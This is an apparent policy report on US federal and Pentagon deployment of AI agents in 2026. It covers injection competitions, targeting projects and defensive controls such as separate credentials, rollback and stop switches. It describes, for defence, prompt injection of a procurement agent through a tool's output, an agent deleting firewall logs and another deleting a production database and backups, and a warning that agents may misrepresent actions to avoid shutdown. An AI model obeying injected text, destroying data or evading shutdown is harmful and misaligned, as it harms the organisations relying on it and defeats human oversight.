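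Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, so at least one success against each shows that none was immune, but not how often an attack on a particular agency would work. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Some models resisted attacks far better than others, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was much less common.

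*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the competition used models from 2025, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, and that the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of them. Current models with extended reasoning on might do better or worse. Gray Swan has kept repeating the exercise, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

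CAISI has also made its own tests more demanding. When it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model in the comparison, picked the most effective one for each harmful task and type of document, and tested that attack on new cases. This is closer to what a real attacker would do than using one standard attack on every model. But all the attacks were public, and the 2025 tests showed that an attack written for a specific model can be much more effective.

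Anyone can send the pension agency a letter, so a fraudster whose first letter fails can send 24 more for the cost of postage. The agency can reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model, but it can't assume the model will refuse every time.

### The argument for fast reversal

*When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience*, an October 2025 commentary in the federal technology news site Nextgov, argued that agencies should accept that agents will make mistakes and prepare to undo them quickly. The public-sector technology chief of Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery products, wrote the commentary, so he had a commercial interest in its conclusion. He wanted agencies to trace every agent action, reverse individual changes without restoring a whole system, rehearse those reversals and aim to recover within minutes. He also wanted people to approve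 sensitive actions in stages, and said agencies should not use agents for sensitive work unless they can audit, explain and reverse what the agents do.

The tests strongly support his premise. Even the best model in the Microsoft-led study failed a third of its attempts, and determined people hijacked every model in the federal competition. The tests also support his preference for reversing individual changes. An agent's errors are mixed in with correct work, and many failed attempts leave extra changes behind, so restoring the previous night's backup would erase good changes along with bad ones.

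His goal of recovering within minutes is harder to defend. Staff cannot reverse a mistake until they know about it, and four in five of the failures examined in the Microsoft-led study ended as if the work were complete. Li and colleagues could spot them because they had the correct final records for each task. The pension agency has no such records, so it would have to check changes against the letters, or ask pensioners to confirm them, before a fast rollback could help.

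None of these tests measured how well an organisation recovers from an agent's failures, so they cannot show that the tools Rubrik's executive recommends would work. Rollback also could not undo some of the harmful tasks in CAISI's 2025 tests, such as emailing confidential files to a stranger.

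## Orders to deploy faster, January to June 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy AI faster and accept more risk, three months after Rubrik's executive urged agencies to prepare for fast reversal. Also in January, the budget office issued a memo that some readers took as a similar order for civilian agencies. President Trump issued a similar order for the national security agencies in June.

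### The Pentagon's January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered every part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to become "AI-first". In his six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race and wrote that officials had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

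He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend, and in that sense he was telling officials to accept some systems that do the wrong thing. In a management memo, the word could also mean agreement among offices, which would be much less alarming. He gave no evidence for his ranking of the two risks and no method for comparing them in a particular case.

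To set the pace, Hegseth named seven projects.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
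| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The leaders had six months, until 9 July 2026, to get a first demonstration from the system's intended users. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees the department's AI work, ranks these additional projects by speed and impact.

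Each project has one leader, so everyone knows who answers for a delay. The monthly reports could make it harder to see who is responsible for a bad result, because Hegseth wanted them to focus on how quickly each project deploys and how long an operation takes from start to finish.

Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The department must therefore be able to replace the model in a working system about as often as vendors release a new one. Replacing a model can invalidate earlier tests and complicate an investigation. He made no exception for systems where a mistake would be especially serious.

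The department depends partly on the companies to meet the deadline. Hegseth ordered contract terms that permit "any lawful use" of a model. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over issues including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In May seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, agreed to supply AI for classified work, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*. Staff who do that work may well not have a new Anthropic model a month after its release.

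The monthly Barrier Removal Board has the widest reach of these mechanisms. It can waive any requirement not set by statute and send other obstacles to senior officials for an immediate decision. Hegseth's list of "blockers" included ATOs, testing and certification. He also wanted more reciprocity, in which one office accepts an ATO that another has granted.

Reciprocity saves a lot of repeated paperwork, and it is reasonable if both offices use the system the same way. But if one office cleared an agent to search maintenance manuals and another connects it to the system that orders spare parts, the first office's paperwork is little help in judging the second office's risk.

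Much of the Pentagon's approval procedure comes from its own policies, which the board could waive. M-25-21 requires chief AI officers to publish and renew their waivers, but Hegseth did not require the board to do either. Unless the board chooses to publish its decisions, people outside the department will not know which checks an agent skipped.

### Agent Network

Hegseth described Agent Network as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps forces take to identify, track and attack a target.

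The department launched the project on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six-month deadline. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The project builds on software from Palantir, which already supplies the department's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company. The first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department wants units to share one network instead of each building its own tools.

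In a hypothetical case, one agent detects from satellite reports that trucks have gathered at a depot. A second checks where friendly units are, and a third drafts three responses, including an air strike. A commander picks one. The agents have saved her staff hours of work and may have let her respond before the trucks moved. But she sees only what the agents show her. If the first agent relied on an old record of what the building is for, all three options rest on the same mistake, and she might not find it even if she compares them carefully.

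In its announcement, the department stressed that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promised rigorous testing. It gave no error rates, test results or measured time savings. By early December, there was still little public evidence of what the project had delivered beyond the launch.

### Enterprise Agents

Enterprise Agents covers office work. Hegseth asked for a playbook for "rapid and secure" agent development and deployment, but it is unclear whether the department has finished it.

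The visible results come from the neighbouring GenAI.mil project, where staff make their own agents with tools that need little programming. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that the platform's more than 100,000 agents were handling about 25,000 sessions a day on unclassified networks. The average agent therefore ran less than once a day. Some probably do useful work daily, but many may be abandoned experiments.

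Hegseth wanted cheap experiments, among other benefits. But a forgotten agent that still holds a credential adds to the damage a failure could do to the department, so a good playbook would need a procedure for retiring agents as well as launching them.

The department has written detailed rules for a related activity, developing software with AI. An instruction from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, review it about as rigorously as human-written code, and have a person approve changes to functions that affect security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The department has evidently not dropped all its checks. But these checks apply before code goes into use, and an agent that edits live records does its damage afterwards.

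### How the directive on autonomous weapons applies

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and last revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

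Agent Network does not fit these categories well. It is not itself a weapon, and as long as a commander selects each target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous at most, even if agents found the target, ranked it above the others and wrote the recommendation. Just Security says it is unclear how the directive classifies this kind of system and that the Pentagon should settle the question.

The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and fielding, but these reviews seem to have been rare, at least in the early years. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Because the directive is department policy, the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it, though the 2026 defence act provides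 for notification of waivers under the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

Much therefore depends on how carefully commanders check what agents recommend. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Many officers would have shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but checking every target for one more minute would have added almost 17 hours of work in total.

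A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The text is looser, since it defines a class of weapons that need no further human intervention and does not ban them. Military doctrine may be getting looser too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage comes from a chapter on the future, and the same document warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

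Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a rushed revision would weaken the testing that guards against friendly fire. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would deal with errors in AI targeting recommendations, the gap into which Agent Network falls, as well as errors in the weapons themselves. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He still thought Congress should write the human role into law. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated directive had appeared publicly by early December.

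Hegseth has gone further with drones and robots, announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed their adoption. The officials planning the command want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they need, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

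### What M-26-05 covers

Some commentators treat the budget office's M-26-05 as the civilian counterpart of Hegseth's order. Jesse Lambert, a management consultant, wrote in FedScoop's *The White House wants quicker AI adoption. Can agencies make it happen?* that M-26-05 calls for a more agile approach to adopting technology, and he cited it as proof that the White House expects faster AI adoption.

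In a two-page memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) explained how agencies should satisfy themselves that commercial products are secure. The memo does not mention AI, set a deadline for deploying anything or shorten an approval process.

Vought rescinded two Biden-era memos on software security. Under the earlier policy, agencies collected a standard form in which software producers attested that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a vendor's software update. Vought considered the process burdensome and unproven. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may continue to use the form and may also require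 a vendor to supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product.

Lambert is right that this gives agencies more discretion. An agency could now ask for less paperwork from a vendor whose agent only searches public documents, and more from a vendor whose agent writes to payment records. M-26-05 does not favour the first choice over the second. A list of software components also doesn't help much with the failures agents are prone to. The pension agency could know every library in its agent's software and still not know that the agent carries account numbers from one case to the next.

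### The June memo to national security agencies

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing a Biden-era memorandum. The new memo is broader and more balanced than either of the January documents. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems.

He wanted these agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". He also required that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test it. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to containment, but an agency could meet the definition even if its correction came too late to help anyone.

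One of his requirements could slow deployment. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official could use that power to keep a well-tested version in service, but a Pentagon official would also be under orders to deploy the vendor's newest version within 30 days.

The order of the deadlines favours speed. Agencies had until 3 September to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to propose standard test methods and baseline security practices. The second deadline fell 267 days after Hegseth's instruction to field new models within a month. Individual programs will have run their own tests during that time, but without a common method it is hard to compare their results or know what a pass meant.

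Trump also defined "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the unclassified orders never use the term. A classified annex may deal with it.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism partly applies to the orders' treatment of safety too. Trump's standards are sound, but he left officials to decide what level of reliability is enough, and the memo gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

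### The case for speed

Hegseth's argument starts with the risk of being slower than rivals. If an opponent's commanders can act on new intelligence in minutes and American commanders need hours, a careful approval process could lead to deaths. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

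This argument is serious where an enemy is competing for time, as in air defence, but much weaker for an agent that processes travel claims. Neither Hegseth nor Trump gave evidence of how quickly rival armies deploy agents or how well those agents work. Haste can also help the rival. Gallego warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into killing allied soldiers or civilians, because the United States could lose its bases in another country after such an incident.

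The need to learn through use is a better argument for deploying quickly, and it applies to civilian agencies too. Hegseth wanted to give operators tools and collect their feedback "within days not years". Outside tests such as METR's cannot show how an agent will handle a particular supply office's forms and exceptions, so the office eventually has to try the agent itself.

Waiting also leaves staff with outdated tools. Lambert describes officials who use a process designed for slow, predictable software to evaluate products that change weekly. Some agencies respond by building their own chatbots on older models, which comply with the rules but frustrate the staff who have to use them. The Microsoft-led tests partly support his complaint. The newest models were much more consistent than their predecessors, so an agency that stays with an older model out of caution may get a less dependable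 agent.

The same tests also show why a fixed deadline is risky. GPT-6 Astra had a lower average success rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency that switched automatically could have gotten worse results on some of its work. This is a reason to test a new model as soon as it comes out, and to keep the old one if it does better.

Delay also carries risks, and Hegseth treated them more carefully in a later memo on counter-drone equipment. In that memo, signed on 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and approvers can grant interim or time-limited permission where testing points to low or manageable risk. The memo does not concern AI agents, but its method would suit them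 because someone has to compare the two risks for each system. In January, Hegseth had decided in advance which risk was greater for all systems.

### What the Pentagon measures

The January strategy could be criticized for measuring adoption instead of reliability. Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed, operation times, system usage and mission impact, and for a benchmark of whether models are "objective". He did not ask for error rates, consistency, incidents or recovery times, though the Chief Digital and AI Office could still choose to count errors as part of mission impact.

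These measures matter because he wanted decisions about funding and about which tools to drop to depend mainly on usage and impact. Suppose two bases each have an agent that places 1,000 supply orders a week. One agent gets 990 right and the other 900, but nobody checks, so both bases record 1,000 completed orders. If the less accurate agent is also faster, it ranks higher and gets more funding.

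Usage is probably a rough measure of reliability when failures are obvious, because soldiers stop using tools that let them down. But most of the failures examined in the Microsoft-led tests looked like finished work. If an agent reported that a soldier's order had gone through, she would have no reason to stop using it until the wrong part arrived.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found weak monitoring when it questioned officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some of them were at an early stage. The evidence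 of understaffing is stronger. The division that helps projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, about one for every hundred projects, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Learning from failure

Hegseth wanted his projects to use "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". Software companies often develop products this way. For example, an agent that draws up duty rosters might put a sergeant on two shifts at once. She complains the same morning, and by the end of the week the developers have found the cause and made the agent check for overlaps. The failure does little harm, and the fix helps everyone on the roster.

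Failures that nobody complains about take much longer to find. Suppose an agent gets 1% of supply orders wrong at random, and reviewers check 20 orders a week. In about 82% of weeks, their sample will contain no errors (0.99^20 ≈ 0.818). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they need to check about 300 orders, which takes 15 weeks. By then, an agent placing 1,000 orders a week will have made about 150 mistakes, and the department could have changed the model three times under the 30-day deadline. If the reviewers checked 150 orders a week, they would need only two weeks. Hegseth's monthly reports track how quickly a project deploys, but the time its staff take to learn about errors also depends on how much they check.

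Some failures cannot be undone, however quickly people find them. During the war in Iran, a strike hit an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS, apparently describing the same strike, reported that American forces had hit the school by mistake and that outdated data had reportedly labelled it a military facility. Neither report establishes that AI chose the target. But an agent that reads the same database would pass on the same label, and a faster system leaves less time for someone to question it. Investigating such a strike thoroughly can help prevent another, but that does not justify fielding a system before testing it.

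Ender's Foundry, one of the projects on Hegseth's list, is supposed to speed up simulation. In a simulation, developers can find failures, such as an agent recommending that a school be bombed, without harming anyone. They could seed the simulated database with outdated labels, run the agent a thousand times and count how often it asks for confirmation. They would miss any problem they had not thought to include, so some faults would still appear only in real operations.

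Early use and quick correction may well be the best way to find those remaining faults in an office agent whose changes staff can reverse. If an agent recommends targets, far more of its faults have to be found before anyone relies on it. Hegseth nevertheless ordered the same speed measures for Enterprise Agents and Agent Network.

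## Security guidance and the controls that limit damage, from May 2026

On 1 May 2026, between Hegseth's January order and the launch of Agent Network in June, six cyber agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The two American agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon. The other four were the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

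The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone takes over its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Developers check permissions only at start-up or fail to separate systems | An attacker moves from a customer-support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
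| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows a malicious request | An insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents update a record, and scattered logs hide which one made the error |

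Attackers cause the damage in three of these cases and may do so in the structural one. Cyber agencies naturally focus on attackers, but that leaves less attention for ordinary mistakes, like the pension agent's carry-over fault, which can happen without an attacker. The reliability tests found many ordinary mistakes.

### How an attacker uses the procurement agent

In the agencies' procurement case, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

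An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The agencies don't specify the tool, but it could be one that looks up delivery dates. The agent reads whatever the tool returns and can approve payments, which the tool can't do. Text that the attacker puts in a delivery report could therefore lead the agent to pay a false invoice or rewrite a contract. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The payment system receives a valid credential and raises no alert. The logs show an approval by an authorised agent, which delays detection further.

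The organisation could have interrupted this attack at several points. If it had given contract edits and payment approvals to separate agents, the attacker would have had to trick both to do the same damage. A later review of permissions might have shown that the agent never needed to edit contracts. Payment software that sent money only to bank accounts already on file would have blocked a false invoice from a new vendor. None of these measures requires the model to recognise the trick, which matters because people hijacked every model in the federal competition.

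### The low-risk limit and its legal force

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This advice applies their view that reversibility and containment should come before efficiency until standards mature.

The agencies don't define low-risk. Taken literally, their advice rules out the pension agent, because bank details are sensitive. It probably also rules out the IRS agents that summarise taxpayers' cases, though they make no final decisions. But the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including agreement between several agents followed by human approval. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for those controls, so the agencies seem to have expected some readers to go further than they advised.

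They also suggest looking for a simpler solution before deploying an agent. The pension agency could offer a secure web form where pensioners enter their own account numbers, and ordinary software could update the records. The form would not help people who write letters, but it might shrink the queue enough for clerks to handle the rest.

US agencies have no legal duty to follow the joint guidance. CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey, but the guidance is not one. In its announcement, CISA (2026) asked readers to "read and implement" the guidance but set no deadline. The advice becomes binding on a particular agent only if someone with authority requires it, for example if the official who signs the agent's ATO makes separate credentials a condition.

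### Estimating the damage before a stop

A simple formula estimates how many records a faulty agent will spoil:

expected wrong changes = changes per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops the agent

If the pension agent makes 600 changes an hour for eight hours and gets 0.5% of them wrong, the agency should expect 600 × 8 × 0.005 = 24 wrong changes. If one mistaken rule affects every record, as in the carry-over fault, all 4,800 changes will be wrong.

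| Fault | Changes per hour | Share wrong | Time until a stop | Expected wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 600 | 0.5% | 8 hours | 24 |
| Scattered errors | 600 | 0.5% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| Mistaken rule | 600 | 100% | 8 hours | 4,800 |
| Mistaken rule | 600 | 100% | 10 minutes | 100 |
| Mistaken rule, slower agent | 60 | 100% | 8 hours | 480 |

Stopping the agent after ten minutes would prevent about 98% of the damage from either fault, but the agency is much more likely to stop it that soon if the fault is the mistaken rule. Suppose a clerk checks one change against the letter every ten minutes. If every change is wrong, her first check reveals the fault, after about 100 wrong changes. If only 0.5% are wrong, her 48 checks that day have about a 21% chance of finding even one error (1 − 0.995^48 ≈ 0.214).

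So scattered errors could continue at 24 a day for weeks, while a mistaken rule does far more damage but is easy to notice if anyone looks. The formula also counts all errors equally, even though a clerk can correct some wrong account numbers in a few minutes before payday, while a wrong number that sends a pension to a stranger may lose the whole payment.

### Identity, credentials and permission checks

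If the pension agent uses a clerk's login, nobody can tell from the payment records which changes the clerk made. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. The payment system should refuse any agent or key that is not in the register.

A separate identity lets staff find every change the agent made and cut off its access without locking out the clerk. It also makes it harder for an attacker's program to pass as the agent. It doesn't make the agent more accurate, so the carry-over fault would still spoil 4,800 records in a day.

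Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. With a key that lasts a year, a thief could keep changing records until somebody noticed. If the key expires after 15 minutes, a thief working at the agent's speed could change 150 records. If it also works only for one open case, the thief could change only one record. But an attacker who controls the agent itself can let it request new keys as usual. Expiry also doesn't stop the carry-over fault, because the agent would collect 32 valid keys over an eight-hour day.

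Checking an agent's permission before every action protects against outdated decisions. Suppose that at nine o'clock the agent receives permission to change a pensioner's record. At noon she phones to say that she never wrote the letter, and a clerk cancels the request. A payment system that checked permission only at nine could still make the change at five past twelve, but one that checks again before each write would refuse it. At five tool calls per letter, the agency would run 3,000 checks an hour. That is fewer than one a second, a light load for ordinary software.

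The check should also cover the person who gave the agent its instruction. In the agencies' firewall case, the update agent had permission to delete the logs but the insider who told it to did not, so a check on the agent alone would have allowed the deletion.

Permission checks don't catch mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take. To catch those, the agency needs to check the content of each change. A small conventional program could refuse any account number that does not appear in the payee's own letter. This would stop the carry-over fault at the first record, because the wrong number comes from the previous letter. The check would fail on handwriting the program cannot read, and it would accept a forged letter, because the letter would contain the fraudster's account number.

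### Network separation

Network separation limits which other computers the agent can contact. The pension agent needs to reach the letter store, the payment records and the service that checks routing numbers, but not the open internet, the agency's personnel files or the agents that handle tax forms.

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, and the two American cyber agencies published advice on handling agent failures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though the three agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy them. They recommend allowing only the connections on a strict list and routing them through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard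 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

If the pension agent followed instructions in a fraudster's letter to upload every payee's record to a website, the gateway would block the upload. Separation would keep a compromised agent from reaching the personnel files, but it cannot protect the payment records, because the agent needs access to them to do its job. Data can also escape through a permitted channel. A malicious letter might cause the agent to include another pensioner's account number in its reply, which the agency would then mail to the fraudster.

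### Rate limits and spending caps

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time. If a software loop made the pension agent attempt 6,000 changes an hour, a limit of 700 would hold the damage to 700 records in the first hour. The limit would not affect the carry-over fault, which runs at the normal speed of 600 changes an hour.

If the agency set the limit at 60, the carry-over fault would spoil 480 records in a day instead of 4,800, but the agent would also leave 4,320 of the day's 4,800 letters unanswered. When every change is wrong, a tighter rate limit reduces the damage and the useful work in the same proportion. A tighter limit is therefore best for catching abnormal bursts, or for a new agent that staff don't yet trust.

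A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend rather than which actions it can take. Banks have long used such caps for staff and customers, but the joint guidance mentions only limits on an agent's use of computing resources, not caps on payments. The pension agent does not send money itself, so its cap would have to apply to the payments its changes redirect.

If the average payment is $2,000, a normal day's 4,800 changes redirect $9.6 million, so the daily cap has to be at least that high. The carry-over fault would redirect the same amount and never trigger the cap. A cap on single payments is more useful. If the agency holds any change that affects a payment above $20,000, a clerk will see the occasional large lump sum before it is redirected. A patient fraudster could still redirect 50 ordinary pensions and collect $100,000.

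Caps on model fees and computing time also protect the agency's budget. In the agencies' structural case, agents keep handing unclear tasks to each other and making more tool calls until the system runs short of resources. A cap would end that loop, but it would also halt any other work that draws on the same budget. It would not stop an action that costs little but does serious harm, such as emailing a confidential file.

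### Delayed commitment, rollback and stop switches

Under delayed commitment, the agent records a change that takes effect only later. The payment system might hold new bank details for 24 hours and text the pensioner the last four digits of the new account. Pensioners who had not changed banks would still be paid on time, so this is much less disruptive than delaying the whole payment run.

If the carry-over fault occurred and 5% of the pensioners who received a wrong number complained within the day, the agency would have a 99.4% chance of hearing from at least one of the first 100 (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994). Scattered errors are harder to catch, because the agency would expect to hear about only one of the day's 24 wrong changes, and the other 23 would take effect. The delay also hurts some people whose details are correct. A pensioner who has closed her old account may miss a payment if the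 payment run falls during the 24 hours. The delay does not protect against leaks, because holding back a change to a record does not hold back information the agent has already sent.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, repairs records well if the system has kept the old values somewhere the agent cannot reach. PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, lacked that protection in May 2026. One of its agents ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

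Rollback can also erase good changes, such as a correction a clerk made by phone the same afternoon. The script should skip any record that somebody has changed since the agent's last edit, and staff should check those records by hand. Rollback also cannot recover money that has already been paid out.

The agency may need to restore the agent as well as the records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that worked. If staff repaired the records but restarted the faulty version, it would damage them again.

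A stop switch limits how long a failure lasts. It should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agencies warn that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The pension agency could instead have the payment system reject the agent's identity. If the system checks permission at every action, the agent's next write fails about six seconds later, but if it checks only at startup, the agent may be able to continue.

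The October practices call for rules on when to shut an agent down, covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Before a restart, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work. If the pension agency had stopped the agent whenever its monitoring was down or unattended, it would have avoided the 37,200 wrong changes made over the unwatched weekend, but no letters would have been answered on those two days.

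False alarms also delay work. Each hour the agent is off leaves 600 letters waiting, and the agency would need 50 clerks, each handling 12 letters an hour, to keep up. A manager who has stopped the agent twice for false alarms may well hesitate the third time.

These controls work much better together. If the agency had a check every ten minutes, a 24-hour hold and a working stop switch, the carry-over fault would leave about 100 wrong changes waiting to take effect, and staff could cancel them before any money moved. Most of the 24 scattered errors would still pass through all three. To reduce those errors, the agency needs a more accurate agent, a content check on every change, or many more people reading letters.

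### Ranking agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius

An agency with hundreds of agents cannot give each one every control. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 22 August 2026) offers a way to decide which agents need the most controls, adapted from the methods banks use to manage the risk of faulty financial models. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve system, but they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own.

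They recommend that an organisation keep a register of its agents and rank each one by how reversible its actions are, its blast radius and its autonomy, measured as the number of steps it takes between human checks. An agent that makes irreversible outside payments with little review ranks far above one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

In the pension agency example, this method corrects a weakness in M-25-21. The agent that only summarises letters would probably not be labelled high-impact, even if its credential could edit every payee's record. That credential would give it a large blast radius on Nagaraj and Lee's register, so the agency would have a reason to remove the write permission. But Nagaraj and Lee don't set cut-offs between the ranks, so two agencies could still treat the same agent differently.

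They also propose a formula for expected harm, modelled on the one banks use for loan losses, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and blast radius. Suppose the carry-over fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring on any given day, repairing a record costs $200, and the fault would reach 4,800 records. The expected harm is 0.001 × $200 × 4,800 = $960 a day. This figure averages many days with no loss and a rare day that costs $960,000. Banks hold capital to absorb losses like that. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agencies and companies have no equivalent for irreversible harm, such as the disclosure of a secret, because money cannot undo it.

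For such harm they derive a test of whether an organisation can rely on detection and rollback. It must prevent the action outright if

θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ)) > B

Here θ is the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, and p is the probability of such a loss under the worst conditions the organisation plans for. τ sets the share of worst outcomes to consider, so τ = 0.99 means the worst 1%. B is the largest average loss the organisation will accept across those outcomes.

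Suppose a catastrophic loss starts at $50 million and has a 0.2% probability, and the agency will accept an average loss of $5 million in the worst 1% of outcomes. The average loss in those outcomes would be at least $50 million × (0.002 / 0.01) = $10 million, which exceeds the agency's limit. The agency should therefore deny the agent the permission it would need to cause the loss, or send the action through a separate process that does not use an agent and has its own authorisation.

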